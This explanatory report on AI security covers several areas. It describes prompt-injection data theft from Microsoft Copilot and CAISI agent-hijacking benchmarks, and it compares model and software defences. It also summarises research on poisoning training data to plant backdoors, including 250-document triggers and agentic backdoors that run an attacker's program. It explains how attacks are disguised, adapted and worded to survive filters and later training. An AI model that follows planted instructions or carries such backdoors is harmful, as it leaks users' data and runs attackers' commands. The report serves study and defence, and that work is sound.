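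Blocking the routes attackers use to extract data one at a time has not been enough. EchoLeak sent data out through Teams, SearchLeak through Bing, and one of the ReLeak attacks through Bing again, weeks after SearchLeak became public. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the two Bing attacks used the same function, but in both, a server that Microsoft trusted fetched an address that the model had written on an attacker's behalf. New Copilot features can also add routes, as when it gained a code interpreter that an attacker could use.

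Copilot continued to follow planted text throughout. TechRadar quotes Cato's finding that Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed the same one when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. The EchoLeak email had used a very similar disguise. Ravia says Copilot used GPT-4 at that time, and Microsoft had added newer models, including some from another provider, before the ReLeak tests. The weakness is therefore not limited to GPT-4, though some models resist such attacks better than others.

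Cato's researchers concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. This seems fair about the model's behaviour but a little harsh on the company. Copilot refused the blunt version of the attack, and before the researchers published, Microsoft fixed every route they had reported. Microsoft's competitors also have no known way to make a model entirely immune.

### Training the model or limiting the assistant

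One response is to make models better at distinguishing instructions from data. Microsoft has promoted Spotlighting as a powerful way to neutralise malicious text in documents. The general idea is to mark where untrusted text begins and ends, and to tell the model in the system prompt not to follow instructions inside the marks. A provider can reinforce this in training by rewarding the model when it summarises a planted instruction without carrying it out.

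This approach addresses the cause, so one improvement could protect against attacks through every exit, including undiscovered ones. It also leaves the assistant as useful as before. The assistant refused direct instructions in the ReLeak tests, which suggests that the simplest attacks no longer work reliably.

Hidden instructions are hard to defend against because the attacker chooses the wording. A test with a fixed list of known attacks measures how well a defence handles those attacks. In an *adaptive* test, the tester studies the defence and changes the attack until something gets through, as a real attacker would. Cato's work on ReLeak was an adaptive test of a product in daily use, and the attack got through. An attacker may need to succeed only once, though a single success doesn't show how often the attack works.

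If each malicious email has a probability *p* of getting past the defences, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends *n* differently worded emails has a 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> probability of succeeding at least once. With a defence that stops 99 percent of attempts, a hundred emails give the attacker a 63 percent chance. A 1 percent failure rate may be tolerable in many software features, but it is poor for a security defence. Real attempts are not independent, since a defence that stops one email will probably stop similar ones, and a hundred strange emails might alert someone. But an attacker can also subscribe to Copilot, test emails on their own account and send the victim only the version that worked.

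The second response is to limit what the assistant can do after a prompt injection succeeds. Microsoft itself advises organisations to assume that indirect prompt injection is inevitable and to design their systems to contain it. In a note on Ravia's *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, Willison (2025), a programmer who comments on AI security, writes that data theft becomes possible when an assistant has access to private data, reads text that an attacker can influence, and has some way to send information out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three conditions stops the theft, however effective the attacker's text is.

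Removing private data would defeat the purpose of an office assistant, though users can disconnect apps they do not need, as Varonis recommends. Cutting off outside text is more practical for some tasks. Reddy and Gujral suggest tracking where each piece of text came from and restricting access accordingly, so that the assistant could not draw on internal files when processing a stranger's email. However, people often need Copilot to use both together, as when an office manager asks it to compare a quote emailed by a supplier with her department's confidential budget.

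Exits are usually the easiest of the three to restrict. Ordinary software could refuse to load any image or open any address that the model has written, or could ask the user first. TechRadar reports that in the ReLeak attacks Copilot sent the information without asking the victim. Users who see many confirmation requests may start to approve them without reading them. Asking would still be safer than relying on the model alone, provided that the software shows the full address and the model cannot change what the user sees.

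Limits of this kind work regardless of the attacker's wording, which makes them the stronger protection against data theft. They do less against an attack that doesn't need to send data out. If a supplier hides an instruction in an email so that Copilot's summary leaves out a price increase, no private data leaves the company, but the office manager reads a false summary. Permission checks and network rules cannot detect that. She has to rely on a model that resists the instruction, or read the email herself.

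## How much of a product's security comes from its model

EchoLeak depended on faults in both the model and the software around it, so it can't show which does more to keep a product safe. Swapping the model, keeping the software the same and attacking the product again is more informative.

### One assistant, different models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs tests of this kind. Its tests measure *agent hijacking*, which is indirect prompt injection against an *agent* (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks).

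CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes the general method. The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task from its user, and something it reads while working contains an attacker's instructions to do something else. If the agent completes the attacker's task, the testers count it as hijacked. The *attack success rate* is the share of scenarios in which the agent is hijacked. CAISI added its own malicious tasks, such as running a program from an untrusted address or emailing a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet.

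In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the US frontier models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away the user's login details. When evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.

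A ratio of 12 doesn't show how often attacks succeed, which matters a great deal to a product maker. It could mean 60 percent against 5, or 1.2 percent against 0.1. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives one pair of rates, from one set of tests in which DeepSeek V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48 percent of hijacking attempts and the leading US model wrote none. If real attacks succeeded at similar rates, the choice of model would be one of a product maker's most important security decisions.

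In July 2026, CAISI ran a newer hijacking test on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a private benchmark, HijackEval, in which agents work with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. The testers used 31 publicly known attacks and four malicious tasks. For each model, they found the attack that worked best for each task and each place it could be hidden, then measured its success on fresh scenarios. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

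The testers also used software that kept generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed US models. This ranking is tentative because this part of the test covered only one malicious task and one hiding place, with five runs. Still, GLM-5.2's results suggest that the gap of 2025 is not a lasting feature of Chinese or open-weight models.

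The 2026 test also changed more than the model. CAISI ran the US models with their providers' added safeguards, as the public receives them. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models without added safeguards, as a company would if it downloaded the weights and used them unchanged. This is a fair comparison for a buyer, but some of the US models' advantage may come from their providers' filters, which are surrounding software too.

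### What a government's comparison of rivals can show

CAISI's choice of subject was not neutral. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and to look for security vulnerabilities in what the plan calls adversaries' AI. In the announcement of the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

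That is a reason to check the work, but CAISI has also published results that are awkward for this message, such as GLM-5.2's clean record against public attacks. In May, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks. It had also chosen its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not keep only the unflattering ones. This precaution matters because V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, but about eight months behind on CAISI's.

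A comparison like the 2025 one can show that particular models behaved differently under particular attacks, but not that nationality was the cause. It covered one Chinese company and two American ones, and companies differ in how much effort they put into training against hijacking. It also doesn't establish how safe a company's own chatbot is. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it ran the weights on its own servers and warned that tests of Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on security.

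The 2025 figures are also getting old, because the twelvefold gap was measured on models that their makers have since replaced. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro reported abilities and costs but no hijacking rates. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested how well another Chinese model could attack computer systems, not how easily an attacker could hijack it.

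### The score depends on the attacker

In January 2025, CAISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model, using some of the office tasks to develop them and the rest to test them. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, even though the model and the software around it had stayed the same.

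CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a much larger contest that supports the same conclusion. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models in the contest, which the company Gray Swan hosted. They succeeded at least once against every model, but how often they succeeded differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always more secure. A product maker therefore can't assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to hijack.

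So the model makes a large difference to the odds, and none of the 13 was good enough to be a product's only defence.

### The same model in different products

CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet also used the same model in different products, on a small scale. The new attacks were written for the office setting but also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings, which had different tools and tasks. An attacker who knows which model a product uses may not need to know much else about it.

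Over five malicious tasks, the attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task. They often got the agent to run a harmful program. They rarely got it to complete a long task, in which it had to email out the user's five largest files, delete them and send a ransom note. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 percent. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance, 25 attempts would have made success practically certain, so the chance must have differed greatly between attacks. The risk therefore depends heavily on which tools the product maker has connected.

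Two of the Stanford researchers who had made the inheritance argument in 2021 went on to test a related idea, that systems which share a component fail the same people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, had ordinary mistakes in mind, such as a job applicant whom every employer's software wrongly rejects. They measured how far failures overlap with a ratio:

*H* = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

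Suppose two lenders' models each misjudge 10 percent of applicants. If their errors were unrelated, about 1 percent of applicants would be misjudged by both models. If the actual share is 3 percent, *H* is 3. An *H* of 1 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

One group of experiments tested the effect of sharing training data. The researchers trained small models on German credit records and US census data to predict, for example, whether a person had a job or health insurance. Sometimes they trained the models on the same people's records and sometimes on different people's records from the same source. Sharing the records usually raised *H*, though in some census experiments it made no difference or lowered it. The average error rates were almost identical either way, so a company that looked only at accuracy would not have noticed the overlap.

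The systems in the other group shared a foundation model, and their results were mixed. The tasks included detecting earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The researchers built some classifiers on CLIP, a foundation model for images, and trained others from scratch. They expected the classifiers trained from scratch to overlap least, but these overlapped most. They suspect that the classifiers trained only on the celebrity photographs all picked up the same quirks of that collection, and that CLIP's much broader training protected against this.

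How people adapted the model also affected the overlap. *Probing*, which leaves the foundation model's weights unchanged and trains only a small classifier on its output, consistently produced more overlap than fine-tuning, for both images and text. But sharing more weights did not always produce more overlap. A light form of fine-tuning that left 99.92 percent of the language model RoBERTa's weights unchanged produced about as much overlap as fine-tuning all of them.

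Building a product on a rented model is closer to probing than to fine-tuning, because the model's weights don't change. We would therefore expect products built on the same rented model to share many errors. This expectation is extrapolated from experiments in which small models classified photographs and film reviews and were not under attack. The experiments are better evidence that sharing a foundation model doesn't always spread failures than of how much it spreads them among today's office assistants.

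Models with different weights can also share weaknesses. After the hijacking contest, the organisers tried successful attacks on models and scenarios other than those they were written for. CAISI reports that some families of attack often still worked, which suggests that the models may have common faults in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but attacks on weaker models seldom worked on more robust ones.

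A product such as Copilot may send different requests to different companies' models. An attacker may not need to guess which model will read the email, because an attack written against the toughest one may also work on the others. Using several providers still helps when one has an outage or ships a faulty update, but it protects less against hijacking than the number of providers would suggest.

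### What the vulnerability records contain

Researchers can also count the flaws found in real products. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, publishes *advisories*, which are notices of security flaws in software packages. For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues collected 295 advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models or related tools. About a fifth had no fix when they gathered the data.

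The programming mistakes behind these flaws were all well known long before chatbots were sold. The most common, with 24 cases, was code injection, in which a program runs text that an outsider supplied. The closely related command injection appeared 22 times, as did unsafe *deserialization*, in which a program rebuilds stored data without checking it and may run an attacker's code in the process.

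The results were different when two of the researchers read 100 of the advisories by hand and sorted them by how an attacker would reach the flaw. They used a list of ten risks from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. An advisory could have several labels, so the counts add up to more than 100.

| Risk | What it means | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | A weak or compromised component, such as a software library, model or plug-in | 44 |
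| Excessive agency | The model has more power or permission than it needs | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input manipulates the model's behaviour | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | Private data gets out | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | Someone can exhaust the machines or run up costs | 17 |
| Improper output handling | Software uses the model's output without checking it | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts training or retrieval data | 7 |
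| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Faults in the numerical index used for retrieval | 1 |

The two remaining risks, leaked system prompts and misinformation, did not appear in the sample. Shifat and colleagues caution that this may reflect what people report and doesn't mean the problems are absent.

More than a third of the advisories had several labels, and the same labels often appeared together. Of the 18 with prompt injection, ten also involved excessive agency. In a typical case, an attacker's text influenced what the model asked a tool to do, no software checked the request, and the tool ran it as a command. GitHub's record of such a flaw may list only "command injection", because the form has no field for whether a model was involved. Someone who classified these flaws only by programming mistake would miss the model's role.

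Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, asked the stricter question of whether an attacker could exploit a flaw without the model. They gathered 2,888 known vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used in AI. Five security researchers traced how each attack would work and judged 2,772 of the vulnerabilities to be unrelated to language models. Another 75 were in software built around language models, but an attacker could exploit them without the model doing anything. Only the remaining 41, the "LLM-in-the-loop" vulnerabilities of the title, needed the model to act.

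The 41 do not include a flaw in Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular library for running models, because a doctored model file could run an attacker's code on the machine that loaded it before the model produced any output. They do include a flaw in Langroid, a toolkit for building agents. An attacker could get the model to write a malicious formula, which Langroid then evaluated without checking, and this could give the attacker control of the computer.

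In 20 of the 41 cases, software ran code or formulas that the model had written. In seven it ran the model's database queries, and in another seven the model chose a tool or filled in the tool's instructions. In the remaining seven, software displayed or interpreted the model's output unsafely. Ma and colleagues also report that only 11 of the 1,229 library flaws collected in the 2025 study of Hugging Face applications required a model.

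These flaws are rare in the records but often severe. About half of the 41 were rated "critical", the highest rating, a larger share than among flaws that did not need the model. The paper gives the gap as 15.5 percent in the abstract and 28.8 percent in the text, so its size is uncertain. Part of the gap may come from how the group is defined. A flaw is included when a model's output reaches something sensitive, such as a program that executes code, and such flaws tend to be serious in any software.

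These flaws were also harder for AI to repair. When 20 combinations of repair software and model tried to fix them, the success rate was on average 10.8 percent lower than for conventional flaws. Nearly three quarters of the attempted repairs either fixed the flaw but broke the feature, or kept the feature working but left the flaw in place. This is understandable, because an agent that calculates formulas for its user, for example, has to run something the model wrote.

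### Why there is no single percentage

Only 41 of the 2,888 records (1.4 percent) involve the model rather than the surrounding software, but these records, like the earlier counts for Hugging Face applications, mostly list flaws in software packages. They have no entry for a model's general tendency to obey a stranger's email, although CAISI measured it at alarming rates. Both studies also cover only open-source software, so a flaw in Copilot would not appear in them. The counts do show that a company with an excellent model can still lose its data because of a missing password check.

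For attacks that go through the model, the model's contribution to the risk and the surrounding software's contribution multiply. Let *a* be the chance that an attacker's text reaches the model, *m* the chance that the model follows it, and *s* the chance that the software lets the resulting action through. The chance of harm from one attempt is then *a* × *m* × *s*. Suppose that *m* is 24 percent for one model and 2 percent for another, and that the text always reaches the model. If the software lets half of the harmful actions through, the attacker succeeds 12 percent of the time against the weaker model and 1 percent against the stronger one. If the software lets through one in a hundred, the success rates are 0.24 and 0.02 percent. The weaker model is 12 times worse in both products, but it is still safer with the stricter software than the stronger model is with the more permissive software.

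The formula is too simple, because a persistent attacker will look for weak points that raise each factor. But it does explain why people who work on different products can disagree about whether security depends on the model or the software, and both seem right. When a summary leaves out a supplier's price increase, *s* is close to 1, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the model. Strict limits on an agent that can run commands or send files can bring *s* close to 0. Most flaws in the public record don't involve the model at all, so the choice between GPT and Claude doesn't affect them.

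## Poisoning a model with 250 documents

The attacks on Copilot and those in CAISI's tests all worked through text that a model read after training. Data poisoning happens during training, and a company that rents the model cannot search the training data for the cause of a defect.

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that they had planted a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes with 250 documents. Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model is an enormous amount. Others have since claimed much more than the experiment showed. An essay reposted on SoylentNews, for example, claims that 250 documents could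 compromise AI models "of any size".

### How a model learns a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, an attacker writes training examples that pair a trigger with a behaviour. For example, the trigger might be the nonsense phrase "velvet harbour nine" and the behaviour might be writing gibberish. Each planted document would then contain some normal text, followed by the phrase and then gibberish. Because the next token after the phrase is gibberish in these documents, training on them makes the model more likely to produce gibberish after the phrase.

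The rest of the training text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so training on it does little to weaken that link. It still teaches the model to make sensible predictions everywhere else, so the model behaves normally when the phrase is absent. Someone who tests the model without knowing the phrase will probably see nothing wrong.

The attacker therefore depends on the clean data too. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-4B, so that a trigger would make it secretly use a tool. Where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 36 models learned the backdoor, and 31 of them misbehaved on at most 2 percent of prompts without the trigger. Where poisoned examples did outnumber clean ones, the behaviour tended to appear on ordinary prompts as well, which would expose the attack.

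### The experiment of October 2025

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a given amount of computing, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They repeated each setup three times with different random starting points, which made 72 models.

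Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from a real document, followed by the trigger and then gibberish made of randomly chosen tokens. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that switches off refusals would have been more alarming, but they could not have measured it at this stage because the model had not yet learned to refuse.

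The researchers judged success by *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss per token. If a model gave every token in a text a probability of 1 in 50, the text's perplexity would be 50. They had each model continue 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably broken by then. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

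The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the size of the training text. It also compares the 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to fill 0.1 percent of the training text, the share used in a well-known 2024 experiment.

| Model (weights) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to fill 0.1 percent |
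|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half the usual text | 6 billion | 0.007% | 3,600 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

In the experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough for both the smallest and the largest model, although they made up only about one token in 620,000 of the largest model's training text. If an attacker had to poison 0.1 percent of the training text, the largest model would require 155,000 documents, nearly 22 times as many as the smallest model with its usual amount of text.

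The assumption that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data was reassuring, because it implied that poisoning gets harder as models grow. If the attacker instead needs a constant number of documents, the work stays the same while the provider gathers text from more places where someone could plant them. Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks become easier with scale. They may be right, but they put the poisoned documents directly into the training data and didn't have to get them past a filter.

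It is less clear why the extra clean text fails to dilute the poison. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theory based on a single artificial neuron. If the neuron can barely change the features it responds to, the trigger's strength must grow in proportion to *π*<sup>−1/2</sup>, where *π* is the poisoned share of the data. If it can learn new features, the required strength grows only as *π*<sup>−1/4</sup>. When the poisoned share falls 10,000-fold, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the first case but only ten times stronger in the second. The theory fits the experiment only loosely, because it models one neuron rather than a language model and still requires a stronger trigger as the poisoned share falls.

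### German answers and harmful requests

Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, to check whether their finding held for behaviors other than gibberish. To save money, they resumed training from published intermediate copies of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

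An attack can take far more than 250 poisoned examples, though. In one test, the model learned the German backdoor from four batches of 1,024 examples, all of them poisoned, or about 4,000 in total. This was true whether it had previously trained on a quarter of its text or nearly all of it. The researchers suspect that packing poison so densely wastes much of it, because the software adjusts the weights only once per batch. The number needed may hardly change as clean data grows, but it can vary with the behaviour being taught and how the poison is delivered.

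Poisoning a model during fine-tuning took fewer examples. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger came after the request. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The models generally still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong.

They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. In a German version of this test, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the attack success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9 percent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 percent of the largest. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the required number grows roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the size of the dataset, so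 it barely increases as the dataset grows. The researchers caution that other formulas would fit about as well.

The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, the number of poisoned ones needed rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced how much each training step could change the weights. An attacker usually doesn't control these settings, so they would have to plant extra examples to be sure of having enough. Getting examples into a fine-tuning dataset is also harder than publishing a web page, but companies often buy this data from outside contractors, and an attacker could be one of them.

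### Getting past the filters

Providers filter web text before they train on it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would get through. They simulated the attack on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, so that they would not have to post anything on real sites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

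*P*(included) = *P*(page has comments) × *P*(comment survives text extraction) × *P*(page passes the filters) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. Most of those pages have no comments section, so the attacker would post about 6,000 comments, which automated tools can easily do.

Even so, 6,000 comments might not plant a backdoor. The simulated comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and Souly and colleagues didn't test anything as short as the comments. Gibberish is also relatively easy to remove. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the training text, as a provider might do to improve its quality, the rewriting removed the gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the planted claims that read like normal prose.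 Graf and colleagues also tested only one openly published set of filters. A commercial provider's filters may be stricter, and outsiders have no good way to check.

Filters have done badly on fine-tuning data, where poison can look like any other example. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a language model acting as a judge and three programs that look for unusual text. Most configurations caught none of the poisoned examples. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), researchers tried to make a model favour a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom. They removed every example that mentioned the subject or that a judge model rated even slightly favourable to it, but the poison survived in the remaining data.

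### Whether later training removes the poison

The models in the 250-document experiment were only pretrained. Commercial models are also fine-tuned after pretraining, which might weaken a backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoor would survive fine-tuning.

Their tests on other models suggest it might not. The German backdoor in Pythia faded slowly when they continued pretraining on clean text. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. They also trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30 percent, and the same method brought it close to zero in Pythia.

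That last test favoured the defender, because the researchers knew what the backdoor did and chose examples that countered it. A provider's ordinary safety training might happen to counter a backdoor that switches off refusals, but it is less likely to counter a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested persistence more directly. Two of them, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, had also worked on the 2025 experiment. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then used three further stages of training, all on clean data, to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

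The backdoor survived all three stages. When a user's request to the largest model included a file path containing the word "anthropic", the model produced the harmful command in 50.9 percent of attempts. Hu and colleagues emphasize a higher figure, 92.7 percent, the share of requests that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. This reasonably measures what a patient attacker could achieve, but a reader could easily mistake it for the chance that a single attempt produces the command. A trigger made of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, worked in only 1.8 percent of single attempts.

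The attack's success depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were worded. Some imitated a conversation in which the agent met the trigger and ran the command. Others stated, in the style of a manual or technical note, that the command belonged with that kind of path. After all the later training, models poisoned with the statements produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of requests, compared with 3.2 percent for models poisoned with the imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a learned way of replying but does not correct a false claim that the model has absorbed. The statements are also harder to filter because they look like normal technical writing.

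It is hard to predict what would happen in a much larger model. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate over 32 attempts rose with model size, from 13.1 percent to 51.9 and then 92.7 percent. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they planted a brand preference with no trigger. Models with 65 million weights kept about 40 percent of the effect after fine-tuning, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. The two experiments differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other. For example, a preference affects ordinary conversation, so clean fine-tuning may have more chances to weaken it than to weaken a backdoor whose trigger never comes up.

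### Worse behaviour takes more poison

In its account of the 2025 experiment, Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The limit matters because when Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, the attack success rate was 0.0 percent after every stage of later training. This held in all five runs, which covered both kinds of trigger and all three model sizes. For their main results, they poisoned 0.1 percent of the training text, or roughly half a million documents.

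A constant count may not apply to this behaviour. With the rare-character trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, the success rate over 32 attempts was 20.8 percent in a 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8 percent in the 4-billion-weight model trained on 100 billion. If only the count mattered, the attack should have worked at least as well on the larger model. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the larger model with the full amount of poison ranged from 3.8 to 20 percent, so chance could explain much of the gap.

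Fine-tuning provides better evidence for a constant count. In the *SilentCall* runs, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But the threshold was higher than for German answers. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

Complicated triggers also take more training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tests backdoors that activate only when several different phrases all appear in the prompt. An attacker might require several phrases so that nobody activates the backdoor by accident. With ten required phrases, most runs failed even with 10,000 training examples.

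So 250 is best read as the number of documents needed to plant a simple trick in a model of up to 13 billion weights. A backdoor that could hurt a product's users seems to need far more, though half a million documents is still only 0.1% of the text that Hu and colleagues used. They doubt that filters can catch nearly every planted document and recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. A product maker can do this without access to the weights, and the check should stop an agent from downloading a stranger's program. It would help less against a backdoor that makes a coding assistant occasionally write a subtle security hole. Hu and colleagues did not test that kind of backdoor.

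### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Some people are already trying to poison models. A campaign called Poison Fountain began in January 2026 with the stated aim of damaging "machine intelligence systems", which its organisers consider a threat to humanity. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the campaign asks website owners to hide links in their pages to computer code with logic errors and other bugs, where the programs that collect training text will find them. An anonymous source told The Register that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies, but Landymore does not confirm this.

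The figure of 250 documents has little bearing on a campaign like this, because its organisers want to make models worse in general and are not planting a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage of this kind. They trained models on partly corrupted text and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

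Δ ≈ *Cε*<sup>*a*</sup>

where *ε* is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Here the percentage does matter. If a provider collects ten times as much clean text and the amount of poison stays the same, the damage shrinks by a factor of about 10<sup>*a*</sup>. Activists would have to produce more and more bad code just to keep up, whereas someone planting a simple backdoor might not.

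A Reddit group devoted to data poisoning, also founded in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The claim probably came from a retrieved post rather than poisoned weights, since a search summary normally relies on retrieval and a convincing false post can change it without any training. If so, removing the post would have fixed the summary, whereas a provider that finds poison in its weights may have to retrain the model.

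The legal position of people who join these campaigns is unclear. US or UK computer misuse laws might apply, according to the essay on SoylentNews about data poisoning as a possible form of civil disobedience.

None of these reports identifies a commercial model whose weights an outsider has demonstrably poisoned. According to TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from*, the activists want to make ChatGPT and Gemini useless. Widespread damage to such popular products would be difficult to miss, so the lack of a confirmed case in these reports is fairly good evidence that the activists have not succeeded. It is weaker evidence that no model has a backdoor, because most providers keep their training data secret and a backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger.

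## Poisoned models that still pass standard tests

A backdoor escapes testing because the testers don't know its trigger, but poisoning can also work without one. If an attacker plants false claims about a medicine, anyone who asks the model about that medicine may get a false answer. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) calls this an "identity trigger" because the attacker leaves the user's question unchanged.

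Before adopting a model, a product maker typically looks at its scores on *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. But researchers have made models that give harmful answers and still get normal benchmark scores.

### False medical articles in the training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues, led from New York University, published the main medical study in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They used the Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have trained models on. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics in each of three fields (general medicine, neurosurgery and medications). About 4.5 percent of the Pile's documents contained references to these topics, more than 14 million in total. The team had GPT-3.5 write convincing medical misinformation, used it to replace 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant material in one field, and trained models on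 the altered text.

The poisoned models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful text on medical subjects that were not targeted. The researchers then reduced the share of poisoned training data to find where the effect would stop. When 0.001 percent of the data was poisoned, more than 7 percent of the model's answers still contained false information.

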